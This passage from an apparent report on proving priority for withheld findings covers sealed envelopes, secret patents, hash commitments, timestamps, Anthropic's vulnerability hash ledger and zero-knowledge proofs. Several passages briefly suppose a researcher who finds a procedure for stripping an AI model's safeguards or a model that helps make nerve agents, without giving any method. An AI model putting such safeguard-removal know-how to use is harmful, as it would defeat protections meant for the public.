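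Cros therefore had the earlier dated description, and some people in France still honour him as an inventor of the phonograph. Edison got most of the credit and all the money because he had built one. Cros had never made a working model, and under a French law of 1844 a sealed note gave no priority over a patent. The envelope did protect both men from a charge of theft, since Edison couldn't have read it and Cros had written it before Edison's announcement. Under the present rules, Cros would have had to wait two years, until April 1879, when Edison was already famous.

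Charles Bertolus, an industrialist from Saint-Étienne, was even further from a working device. In February 1901 he sealed a proposal to replace the carbon filaments in light bulbs with metals that withstand high temperatures, such as tungsten. Carbon filaments turned only a few percent of their energy into light, and he understood that a hotter filament would convert more. Tungsten-filament lamps later lit homes for most of the twentieth century.

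When the commission opened the envelope in 2010, it found nothing about how to make such a filament, which was the main difficulty because tungsten is stiff and brittle. The Hungarian company Tungsram, which patented a tungsten lamp in 1903, coated a carbon thread with the metal and then heated the thread until the carbon evaporated. Mass production began only after 1910, when William Coolidge of General Electric found a way to draw tungsten into thin wire. Bertolus's date is secure, but by then he had only a good guess about which material to try. Carosella and Buser doubt that he could have won priority even if he had kept going.

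### The rays that did not exist

In March 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. X-rays and radioactivity were recent discoveries, and physicists were eager to find more. Blondlot said nearly every substance gave off N-rays, and that they slightly brightened a faintly glowing screen in a dark room. More than 300 articles on them appeared within three years.

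British and German laboratories couldn't reproduce the effect, so the journal *Nature* asked the American physicist Robert Wood to investigate. During a demonstration in the dark, Wood secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed. Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays. When Wood put the prism back, the assistant noticed the movement, assumed he was removing it, and no longer saw the rays. Wood published his account in September 1904, and enthusiasm soon collapsed. Blondlot and the others had seen what they expected to see, and nobody accused him of fraud.

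Blondlot published 14 notes on N-rays in the Academy's journal in 1903 and 1904. For four of them, he had deposited a sealed envelope with a very similar title weeks or months earlier. Other researchers also sealed N-ray results, and the Academy was still receiving envelopes at the start of 1905. N-rays do not exist, so nobody wanted to challenge these researchers for priority, and none of them ever asked for an envelope to be opened.

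In this case the Academy's registration system correctly recorded who had submitted what, and when. But the secretary who registers a closed envelope can't assess its contents, so a false result gets the same number and receipt as a true one. Vale and Hyman would say that the deposit does not validate the claim at all. For an ordinary discovery this may not matter much, because other scientists can test the claim once the author publishes. But if the author means to keep a hazardous finding sealed for decades, nobody else can tell during that time whether it is a false discovery like N-rays.

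### Erren's proposal

Writing in the journal *Medical Hypotheses* in 2008, the German epidemiologist Thomas Erren proposed reviving the sealed envelope, with academic journals holding the deposits. He thought researchers should be able to claim priority for ideas and data that still lack support and "might mislead when published too early" (quoted in Collins, 2019, *Cryptographic Methods with a Pli Cacheté*).

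Huygens had used his ring anagram similarly, to gain time for testing. Blondlot, however, published within weeks or months even though sealed envelopes protected his priority. An envelope removes one reason to hurry, but a scientist who is convinced of a result and wants recognition still has others.

A journal may also be a poor choice of keeper, because it may later have to judge the paper that grows out of a deposit, and its editors and referees often work in the same field. Collins would instead have researchers make deposits with a library or an open repository at every stage, from the hypothesis through each day's data to the conclusions. The library would receive only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so its staff would have nothing to read or leak. Researchers would have to keep the files safe themselves. Collins admits that researchers could easily forget to make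 deposits, and would prefer to make them compulsory.

Erren's proposal suits a researcher who is waiting to find out whether a result is right. Once she is sure, she can publish and open the envelope if anyone disputes the date. But if the finding is hazardous, stronger confirmation that the method works gives her more reason to keep the envelope closed.

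## Patent priority dates and secret patents

A patent application also starts out as a sealed claim. The patent office normally keeps the dated application secret for about eighteen months, without letting the applicant add to it, and then publishes it.

A patent is a legal right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to twenty years. Its priority date is usually the day the inventor first filed an application describing the invention. Anything public before that date is treated as already known and can count against the patent. If two people independently invent the same thing, the one with the earlier priority date normally gets the patent. The United States used to favour whoever invented first, but it switched to the first to file in 2013 (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). A dated notebook is therefore much less useful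 to an American inventor than it once was.

### One application, from filing to publication

Suppose an engineer in Berlin files a German patent application for a new battery on 1 March 2027. She has until 1 March 2028 to file in other countries that belong to the Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty that nearly every country has joined. If she files in Japan in February 2028, the Japanese patent office judges her battery against what was known in March 2027.

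The Convention, which the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) reprints for its examiners, protects her later filing from anything that happens in between. A rival's application or a published article can't invalidate it, and a rival who starts using the battery in those months gains no right to continue. But the March date covers only what she disclosed in March. If she adds a better electrolyte to the Japanese version, that improvement gets the later filing date.

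The offices publish her applications around 1 September 2028, eighteen months after the priority date. She can prevent this by withdrawing them in time, but then she gets no patent.

American law offers two ways to keep an application secret for longer. A provisional application is a cheap first filing that sets a priority date and lapses after twelve months. The USPTO doesn't examine or publish it, although the public can read it once a published application claims its priority date. An applicant can also ask the USPTO not to publish the full application at eighteen months, if she certifies that she won't seek a patent in any country that does publish then. This rules out patents in most large markets. Her application then stays secret until the USPTO grants the patent, or indefinitely if she abandons it first.

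An inventor can't patent an invention in the United States and keep it secret, because the patent must describe it in enough detail for a person with ordinary skill in the field to make and use it. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) describes this as a bargain more than two centuries old, in which inventors disclose their work in exchange for a limited monopoly. It also calls patent filings the world's largest database of open-source intelligence. A granted patent on a hazardous finding could be worse than an ordinary paper, since an examiner may reject an application whose instructions are incomplete.

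### A right to exclude is not credit

Patent priority and scientific priority are easy to confuse because both reward being first. Vale and Hyman point out that a patent office follows written national rules and reaches a yes-or-no decision, which a court can overturn. Scientists have no such office and settle priority gradually and worldwide, mostly by whom they cite. A patent is also meant to let its owner stop others from using an invention or charge them for it, whereas scientists disclose results so that others will build on them.

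Patents and scientific credit can go to different groups, as happened with CRISPR gene editing. In 2014 the USPTO granted an important CRISPR patent to the Broad Institute in Massachusetts for work led by Feng Zhang. The 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Charpentier and Doudna, whose side had filed its own patent application months before the Broad did. The Nobel committee did not have to follow the patent examiners, and the prize gave Charpentier and Doudna no right to stop the Broad from using its patent.

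### Dated proof without a patent

Under France's law of 1844, as quoted in Pour la Science, a memoir deposited under seal with a learned society did not count as prior art if it was opened after someone had applied for a patent. Prior art is earlier knowledge that can show an invention isn't new, so a sealed note opened that late had no priority over the patent.

France replaced the 1844 law in 1968, but the result is the same today. Prior art now consists of everything that reached the public before the filing date, and earlier patent applications that the office publishes later. Unlike a secret memoir of the same date, a patent application that is still secret can therefore defeat a rival's later one. This seems fair, because the applicant has started the process of publication, while the memoir's author may never tell anyone.

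The memoir's author has a defence if the patent owner sues. Article L613-7 of the French Intellectual Property Code lets anyone who possessed the invention in France in good faith before the patent's filing or priority date continue using it.

French inventors often use a Soleau envelope to prove the date of an invention. The envelope is named after Eugène Soleau and has been in use since about 1915. The paper version has two compartments, each holding an identical description of up to seven sheets. France's patent office, INPI, marks the envelope with the date, keeps one half and returns the other, which the inventor must leave sealed. INPI's *Chiffres-clés de la propriété industrielle* lists 36,731 deposits in 2016, hundreds of times as many as the Academy receives in a year.

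INPI launched e-Soleau, an online version of the Soleau envelope, on 15 December 2016. INPI's current guide, *Déposer une enveloppe eSoleau* (2025), presents it as a way to prove that a creation existed on a certain date. A deposit isn't a patent or any other property right, and INPI in principle keeps it for only five years, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Establish certain proof of the origin and date of the confidential information*.

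A secure date doesn't guarantee that the defence will succeed. The French ear, nose and throat society SFORL (2024) advises that the user must show at least that they understood the invention, and that courts disagree about whether they must also have put it into practice. The Kluwer Patent Blog (2015) reports that in May 2014 a Paris court rejected a defence based on plans for carrying out an invention because it did not think the plans proved possession. The right is also hard to sell because it can be transferred only with the business that uses it.

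The defence suits a manufacturer with a trade secret. A researcher who withholds a hazardous method does not want to exploit it, so she would need the envelope only to prove when she had the method, and she might need that proof for much longer than five years.

### Szilard's secret patent

A state can also grant a patent and keep it secret. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron hit a nucleus and released two neutrons, and each of those did the same, the number of neutrons would double at every step. A large enough mass of the right material could then produce power or explode. He applied for British patents on the idea in 1934.

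Szilard understood the patent's military implications and did not want it published. British law allowed the government to keep it secret if he transferred ownership to a military department. The War Office saw no reason for secrecy and turned him down in 1935, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936. The British Patent Office published it in 1949.

Szilard knew the principle but not which element would work, and one of his main candidates was beryllium. By December 1938 his experiments had gone so badly that he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent. Early in 1939 he learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus, and he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter. An author's judgement of how dangerous a result is can change completely within weeks, which is a reason not to end secrecy because of one letter written in discouragement.

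The patent is good evidence that Szilard had the idea by 1934, and people now generally credit him with it. It is hard to tell how much of that credit he owes to the patent, because he also worked openly on uranium from 1939 and helped Enrico Fermi design the first nuclear reactor. Their American patent on the reactor, filed in secret in 1944, became public in 1955. Keeping the 1934 patent secret could not stop others from discovering the underlying physics, and in 1939 Szilard began urging other physicists to withhold their papers on uranium.

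### American secrecy orders

Szilard asked for secrecy, but under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can also impose it on an applicant who wants to publish. The country first used secrecy orders in the First World War. Congress made the power permanent partly because, as Nestor explains, the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime orders and exposed the inventions they covered.

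USPTO staff screen every new application, including provisional ones, against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence agency. If the head of the agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) states that an examiner can continue to assess the application until it is ready for approval, but the USPTO will not publish it or grant the patent. The order lasts one year, and the agency can have it renewed every year without limit.

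The secrecy order forbids the applicant and anyone else who knows of the invention from disclosing it without permission. A deliberate breach can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The applicant can petition to have the order lifted, then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor thinks success is unlikely because applicants may not know why the order was imposed. The USPTO expects only about five such petitions a year.

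The latest official table is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which gives the USPTO's own figures:

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

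The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024. Most orders cover inventions made by the government or its contractors. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) gives figures of 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new ones on private inventors in fiscal 2025, but he doesn't cite an official table.

The list of subjects that can lead to a secrecy order today is secret. The list from 1971 included solar cells and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. When the US government released the 2009 list, it blacked out everything except broad headings such as "Vehicles". Britain released a similar list in 2008 with few deletions, so Nestor doubts that the American one needs so much secrecy.

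Applicants can claim compensation for losses caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, an agency that can't agree on a full settlement with the inventor may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But an inventor who may not show the invention to customers or investors has trouble proving what they would have paid. In *Constant v. United States*, a court accepted in 1980 that lost financing and licensing deals could support a claim, but after a trial the inventor got nothing because his evidence was too speculative. A congressional report that year called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Even a generous payment would cover only economic damage, while an academic's main loss might be citations or a job.

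The system also depends on the inventor filing before publishing. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA) had a secrecy order placed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but after protests it withdrew the order within two months. The NSA's director said the next year that the question of an order would not have arisen if the inventor had published in an academic journal. American law still gives inventors up to a year to file after they publish. Nestor argues that the 2013 reform made publishing first more attractive, because an early disclosure can stop a rival's later disclosure from counting against the patent.

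### Which hazardous AI findings could use a patent?

Plenty of AI work is patentable. Esfandiari (2026) reports in *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* that AI patent grants worldwide have passed 100,000 for the first time. But many findings a researcher might want to withhold aren't inventions. For example, she might notice that a popular model gives reliable help with making a nerve agent, or work out a formula that predicts when models acquire that ability. American courts do not allow patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena or abstract ideas, and the European Patent Convention excludes discoveries and mathematical methods as such.

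A procedure for stripping the safeguards from a model is a better candidate for a patent, since she could describe it as a series of steps that a computer carries out. A European examiner might refuse it on grounds of public order or morality. If she did get the patent, the office would publish her instructions. She could sue people who followed them without permission, but the threat of a lawsuit would be unlikely to deter someone planning a serious attack.

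She could instead file a provisional application in the United States, let it lapse and later order a certified copy to prove the date. Because the USPTO doesn't examine provisional applications, this would work even for an observation or a formula that nobody could patent. But it would give her no more than an ordinary sealed envelope would.

Her filing would still go through the security screening. A secrecy order would keep the finding unpublished and preserve her filing date, as she wants, but she would lose control of the finding. A defence agency would have the method and might use it. She would need the government's permission to warn the company whose model was vulnerable or to describe the work to a hiring committee. If a rival who didn't know about the order published the same finding, she would also need permission to reveal her earlier date.

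## Hash commitments and digital timestamps

An academy or a patent office can certify the date of a document only by holding it, so the author has to trust its staff. A hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, removes the need for that trust. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or make a different file with the same hash. An author can therefore publish the hash, keep the file private, and produce it years later for anyone who wants to check it against the hash.

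Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different hash. The website Kalzumeus gives the example "This is what a hash looks like." Under SHA-512, a standard hashing method, the hash of this sentence begins 9ca61274. Without the full stop, the hash begins 19e38c49.

Computer security researchers call the practice "dropping a hash". Suppose one of them finds a way to break into Google. She writes it up, posts only the hash somewhere public where she can't edit it later, such as a mailing list, and tells Google privately. Once Google has fixed the problem, she publishes the write-up and points to the old post. As Kalzumeus explains, a discovery like this can lead to job offers and consulting contracts, and without the hash she would have trouble showing that she knew about the flaw before Google announced it.

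### Making and opening a commitment

A careful version of the commitment has five steps:

1. The author writes the report and puts her name in it.
2. Her computer generates a salt, which is a string of random data, for example 128 random bits.
3. She computes c = H(salt ‖ report), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that she puts the report directly after the salt.
4. She publishes c and keeps the salt and the report secret.
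5. To open the commitment, she reveals both. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

*Incentive-based integration of useful work into blockchains* (2019), a proposal for paying people to solve useful computing problems, uses the same procedure. Each competitor first submits a hash computed from the solution and a random number, then reveals both inputs after the contest closes, so that nobody can copy a rival's answer.

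The report should include the author's name because anyone can copy a published hash. A copyist couldn't open the hash, but once the author opened it, the copyist could claim to have had the same report all along. The salt should also have a fixed length. Otherwise, a dishonest author whose report began "It is false that" could later claim that those words were the end of the salt.

Readers accepted Newton's anagram even though he left out a *t*, but a hash must match exactly. If the author loses the salt, or her word processor changes one character when it resaves the file, she can't open the commitment.

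A hash commitment is binding only if nobody can make two different documents with the same hash. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a hash that they said committed them to a prediction of who would win the 2008 American presidential election. They had made a dozen documents naming different winners, all with the same hash. They used MD5, a hash function that cryptographers had already broken, to show why people should stop using it. Nobody has made two documents with the same hash using SHA-256, SHA-512 or the newer SHA-3.

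### Why a short claim needs salt

Kalzumeus states that nobody can produce a text matching a hash without already knowing the exact text. This is true of a long report, but a short claim is easy to guess.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain AI model reliably helps with making a certain nerve agent, and publishes the unsalted hash of one sentence saying so. A reader who suspects the topic could combine 200 models, 500 dangerous substances and 10,000 wordings into a billion candidate sentences, which a good graphics card can hash in about a second. If one of them matches, the reader knows what she found. Hooke's anagram had the same weakness, but a solver had to do the work by hand.

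With a 128-bit salt, the reader would have to try every sentence with each of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. At a trillion guesses a second, this would take about 10¹⁹ years for a single sentence. The salt needs only to be random and to stay secret until the opening.

Salt is no use when people want outsiders to be able to test guesses. Kryptos, a sculpture at the CIA's headquarters, carries a coded passage that nobody had solved by June 2026, when the investment firm Paradigm (2026) announced that it had taken over the secret. The artist, Jim Sanborn, typed the answer into a new computer, which hashed it and sent the hash to a Google service. The service combined the hash with a secret key to produce a tag. Solvers can submit an answer, which is right if it produces the same tag. Each attempt costs $1, to stop people from making huge numbers of guesses. If Paradigm had published the hash,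 solvers could have tested billions of answers on their own computers for free.

### Proving the date

A hash commits an author to a file's exact content but contains no date. She also needs a timestamp, which is evidence outside her control that the hash existed by a certain time.

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the American telephone laboratory Bellcore, worked out how to timestamp digital documents. They wanted a service that could date documents without access to them, and whose staff couldn't falsify the date. The more obvious solution was a service that received documents and recorded the date, much as the Academy of Sciences in Paris does.

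Under their scheme the client sends only a hash. The service returns a certificate with a serial number, the time, the client's name and hash, and a hash calculated from the previous certificate. Each certificate therefore depends on all the earlier ones. To backdate a false certificate to last March, the service would have to change every certificate issued since, and other clients already hold those. A service could still invent a false chain in advance, with imaginary clients. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, made this much harder by printing a hash that summarised its records in the *New York Times* every week from 1995. To change an old record unnoticed, somebody would have had to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

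Most commercial timestamping authorities offer a simpler service in which the author sends a hash, and the authority adds the time, digitally signs the two together, and returns them. Readers have to trust the authority to keep its clock accurate and its signing key secret, because anyone who stole the key could sign any date. Signature methods and hash functions can also be broken over time, so an author who expects to withhold a report for decades should get a new timestamp, covering both the report and the old timestamp, before that happens.

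A public blockchain applies Haber and Stornetta's idea without a company in charge. In Bitcoin, thousands of computers keep copies of the same chain of records, called blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before. Adding a block takes a lot of computation. To change an old block, a forger would have to redo that work for it and every later block, faster than everyone else adds new ones. The times recorded in the blocks can be off by an hour or two, which hardly matters for scientific priority.

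A free service called OpenTimestamps combines hashes from many users into one and records only the combined hash in the Bitcoin blockchain. Each user keeps a small file that links their own hash to it. A researcher with a hazardous finding can therefore timestamp it without telling anyone that she has a result. If she posted a hash under her name, it might set off a rival search, as the Navier–Stokes rumour did.

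### Opening one item without the rest

A hash tree commits an author to many items with a single hash. Casas and Fidler (2024), in *TOPO*, explain the structure with four items. The author hashes each item to get H₁, H₂, H₃ and H₄, then hashes these in pairs, and finally hashes the two results together:

H₁₂ = H(H₁ ‖ H₂)

H₃₄ = H(H₃ ‖ H₄)

root = H(H₁₂ ‖ H₃₄)

She publishes only the root. To open item 3, she reveals that item along with H₄ and H₁₂. A reader hashes item 3 to get H₃, combines it with H₄ to get H₃₄, combines that with H₁₂, and checks that the result matches the published root. This confirms that item 3 was in the original set while showing the reader only hashes of the other three. Opening one item out of a million takes only 20 extra hashes. Each item needs its own salt, or the reader could guess the contents of the other items from their hashes.

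A researcher who had found a way to strip a model's safeguards could seal the method, the test results and a defence as separate items. She could later reveal the defence and prove she had it by a certain date, while keeping the method sealed. Readers would still have no evidence that the sealed item contained a working method.

The cosmologists Casas and Fidler wanted evidence that researchers hadn't adjusted an analysis after seeing the answer. In their scheme, a research team publishes a hash of its code and settings before looking at the data, and later builds a hash tree from the program's outputs in the order it produced them. A sceptic can then rerun only the beginning of the calculation and compare the results with the first few hashes. The team eventually has to publish the code so that sceptics can do this, which rules out the check when the code itself is hazardous.

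### What a hash does not prove

In February 2001, members of an online discussion about scholarly archives were considering how to protect patent claims. J. Adrian Pickering suggested that an author could file just the hash of a preprint, with "absolutely NO possibility of disclosure whatsoever". The mathematician Greg Kuperberg replied, apparently as a joke, that he had found a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave its "cryptographic hash key", a string of letters and digits that looks like random typing, and offered to reveal the document if the National Science Foundation gave him a grant (Kuperberg, 2001, *Re*).

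Fermat claimed a proof too long for the margin of his book, and mathematicians waited more than 350 years for one. The only known proofs are long and difficult, so a short one would be remarkable. But Kuperberg's readers couldn't tell whether his string came from a brilliant proof, a wrong one or no proof at all. He added that there could perhaps be an archive for the hashes of good ideas, but that it shouldn't be one meant for sharing papers.

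His objection is strong against rewarding an unopened hash, but much weaker against using a hash to settle a date after publication, which is all that most security researchers use it for. A hazardous finding falls between these cases because the author may want some credit during the years when nobody can read the report. To get it, she would need additional evidence that the hidden result is real.

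A hash doesn't prove originality either. A referee who hashes a manuscript sent to him in confidence gets a valid timestamp for somebody else's work, and he might appear to have been first if the real author never obtained an earlier one. Jackson's envelope about ether had a similar limit.

A hash also does not show that its author made only one commitment. This is the easiest weakness to exploit, and careful readers can miss it because everything they check is correct.

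### Ten sealed predictions

When Szilard applied for his patent on the chain reaction in 1934, he didn't know which element would work. A dishonest physicist in the same position, but with access to modern hashes, could write ten short notes, each claiming that a different element, such as beryllium, thorium or uranium, will sustain a chain reaction. He could then salt and hash each note and get them all timestamped. In 1939, when physicists realised that the answer was uranium, he could open the uranium note and destroy the other nine.

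The hash matches, the date is real, and the prediction is right. If the ten elements had looked equally likely, an honest physicist with one sealed guess would have had a one in ten chance of this success. The dishonest physicist was certain to succeed as long as the answer was among his ten. Readers see the same evidence in both cases, so they can't tell from it whether the physicist foresaw the answer or sealed all ten guesses.

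The same trick was possible with anagrams and sealed envelopes, but hashes make it almost effortless because nobody has to receive or count them. Timestamping a hazardous finding privately keeps it from attracting attention, but also makes this cheating easy to conceal.

Someone can commit to ten contradictory one-line predictions and later reveal only the one that proved correct. This is much harder to do with long, detailed reports, because each would need a different account of the experiments with plausible data, although an AI model would now make these easier to write. The danger is greatest for forecasts, conjectures and claims that a method will work.

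Casas and Fidler propose that researchers sign each hash with a key tied to their public identity, and argue that this stops people from running many analyses and publishing only the favourable ones. Signing helps if readers count only signed hashes that the researcher posted in public at the time, since they can then ask about any whose files she never revealed. But a signature alone can't stop her from timestamping other files privately or under another key.

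The better remedy is to declare every commitment, including the failures. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, set out a protocol for this on 24 October 2026. His company, Loxyn, makes software that tries to spot medical research topics before they become popular. He has sealed six lists of predictions, which he will judge in early 2029 and early 2030. The protocol limits selective reporting in several ways:

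- Each list has exactly twenty places, so he can't keep adding topics until one succeeds.
- He fixed the test of success in advance. A topic succeeds if the number of papers on it triples within three years and reaches at least 100 a year.
- He will compare the result with a random draw from the same candidates. In past years about 22 percent of such draws would have succeeded, or between four and five topics out of twenty.
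- If he withdraws a list, its timestamp stays in Bitcoin, and he declares the withdrawal in a later record.

In the two newest lists, each of the twenty places has its own 16-byte salt, so Gracia can reveal one place without revealing the others. He also promised that if the lists do no better than chance, he will publish that result and report that the software's earlier success was an illusion created by hindsight.

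The protocol deals well with the ten-notes problem as long as Gracia follows it, but outsiders can't fully check that he does. He doesn't publish the lists, the software's specification, or the records in which he lists his hashes and declares his withdrawals. Readers can confirm that each sealed record existed on its date, but not that there is no seventh list. Gracia, who makes the declaration, also has a commercial interest in the result.

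A public register run by someone other than the claimant would be stronger evidence of priority. In July 2026 the Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project that uses computers to find formulas for mathematical constants, invited people and AI systems to prove a set of them. Its website listed the name, hash and time of each submission but kept the content private. For formulas nobody had yet proved, the organisers promised to credit successful authors in order of submission.

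This public register shows that one entrant submitted more than 20 times, another sent in the same two files again several days later, and the last entry arrived nearly three minutes after the deadline. Repeated entries aren't suspicious here, since there were many formulas and people may have revised their proofs. But the list would make it hard for an entrant to reveal one right answer and hide nine wrong ones. However, it doesn't reliably identify entrants. Some gave only initials and one gave the name "11", so a cheat could have entered several times under different names.

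### Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

The largest current experiment with hash commitments concerns findings that are hazardous to disclose. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to break into software. More than 99 percent had not been fixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published SHA-3 hashes of 15 reports and attack programs, and promised to release the documents once developers had had time to fix the flaws. They concede in a footnote that the files "could be empty", since the hashes prove nothing about their contents.

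Ten days later the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie complained that the public had "remarkably little" with which to judge Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* compares the announcement to a highlight reel. Anthropic hadn't revealed how often Mythos raised a false alarm. The hashes couldn't show this rate, because Anthropic had chosen which 15 documents to hash. Even if all 15 were excellent, readers would know nothing about the thousands of others.

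In May Anthropic opened a public ledger of hashes. When Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a security mailing list about it the next day, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the people who maintain the affected software. The figures had grown a great deal by 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026):

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
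| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Hash entries in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

"Disclosed" here means that Anthropic has told the maintainers, not the public. Before then, the ledger shows only a hash and a date. Once the maintainers have been told, it adds the severity, and after the disclosure deadline, the name of the software and the type of flaw. Readers can then download the original record and check its hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the record's contents, which include a technical description and the steps for reproducing the flaw. It doesn't list a salt, but this probably matters little, since an outsider would have to guess a long technical document word for word.

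Anthropic does not delete hashes. If it retracts a finding, discovers that the finding is a duplicate, or edits the details and so has to make a new hash, the old entry stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. Three of the totals fell in November because the company found that many of its reported flaws duplicated others on its list. Removing these entries would have helped a company that wanted to show only its successes. Readers can't see what was in an entry that Anthropic withdrew before opening it, but they can count such entries.

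The dates are much weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first put it in the ledger. An outsider who saved a copy of the page in June can prove that a hash existed by June, but has to trust the company about anything earlier. Anthropic publishes a hash of the ledger's data with each update. If it also recorded that hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, outsiders could verify a date by which each entry existed, at almost no cost.

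The dates could matter, because other people find the same flaws. In June, Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the security company AISLE had discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. For several other entries, the fix seemed to be older than Anthropic's report. If Anthropic claimed to have found such a flaw first, its own date would be poor evidence. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, also noticed that the ledger left out a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicised in April. Anthropic's November list includes it, but the omission shows that a ledger can be missing findings even if no entry is ever removed.

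The November figures partly answer Schneier and Lie. Outside firms judged 94.2 percent of the flaws they reviewed to be real. But they reviewed only about one in six of the possible flaws, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious, so the rest may contain more false alarms. Anthropic also hired the firms. This evidence comes from people who read the reports and tested the flaws, while the hashes only make it harder for Anthropic to change the reports afterwards.

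### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions to test AI systems (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Each question had come up in the research of one of them, who had solved it without publishing the solution. They posted the answers in encrypted form and promised to unlock them on 13 February. This would let everyone see that the mathematicians had written their answers before seeing what the AI systems produced.

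An encrypted file, unlike a hash, contains the whole answer in scrambled form. If the original is lost, anyone with a copy of the file and the key can still read the answer. But encryption is riskier for a hazardous finding, because the author can't take the file back once it is public, and a leaked key would expose everything. With some kinds of encryption, an author can also prepare one file that yields two different texts under two different keys, so it is safer to publish a salted hash of the text as well.

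Encrypting the answers couldn't hide other copies of the same ideas. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that an internet archive held a sketch of the proof for the first problem, taken from its author's website, and that a proof nearly identical to the one for the ninth already existed.

The AI companies, in contrast, needed to show that they had finished before the answers came out. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) dates the release of its ten attempts to midnight Pacific time at the start of 14 February, around the time the mathematicians unlocked their solutions. It doesn't mention a hash, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had posted one elsewhere. A hash posted a day earlier would have ruled out any suspicion that OpenAI had changed its proofs after reading the official ones. Such copying is unlikely anyway, because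 OpenAI had hardly any time for it and later accepted that its solution to the second problem was wrong.

A hash would not have settled the larger dispute, which was about how much help the AI had received. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had suggested strategies to retry, asked the AI to expand some proofs after feedback from experts, and picked the best of a few attempts on some problems. Picking the best attempt is a mild form of selective opening, though OpenAI declared it. In the next round, which ran from March to June, the organisers ran and graded the tests themselves instead of relying on companies to report their own attempts (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

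## Proving that a withheld result is real

Kuperberg could joke about the hash of a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because his readers could not tell whether the proof existed. For some kinds of result, a zero-knowledge proof removes that doubt by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) sets out the theory, starting from the observation that an ordinary proof usually reveals much more than the truth of the theorem.

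### Blum's locked boxes

Suppose Alice has a map of towns and roads and says she knows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. She could prove it by showing Bob the route, but he might then claim to have found it himself. In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, the computer scientist Manuel Blum (1987) described how she could convince him without revealing the route. He had presented the method to a congress of mathematicians the year before.

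With only five towns Bob could easily find a route on his own, but the method is the same for a map so large that no computer could find one in a reasonable time. It works in rounds:

1. Alice shuffles the towns and locks each name in one of five numbered boxes. For each of the ten pairs of numbered boxes, she locks another box containing a 1 if a road joins the two towns and a 0 if it doesn't.
2. Bob tosses a coin.
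3. On heads, Alice opens all fifteen boxes, and Bob checks that they match the map.
4. On tails, she opens only the five pair boxes along her route. Bob sees five 1s that make a loop through all the numbered boxes. The names stay locked, so he can't tell which town is which.

Alice then shuffles the towns again for the next round. If she doesn't know a route, she can lock up the true map and fail on tails, or invent a map with a loop she knows and fail on heads. She has at most an even chance of passing each round, and at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of passing 20 rounds.

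Bob learns nothing about the route. On heads he sees a shuffled copy of a map he already had, and on tails he sees a random loop, either of which he could have made himself. He could even fake a record of the whole game by choosing the coin tosses in advance and filling the boxes to match.

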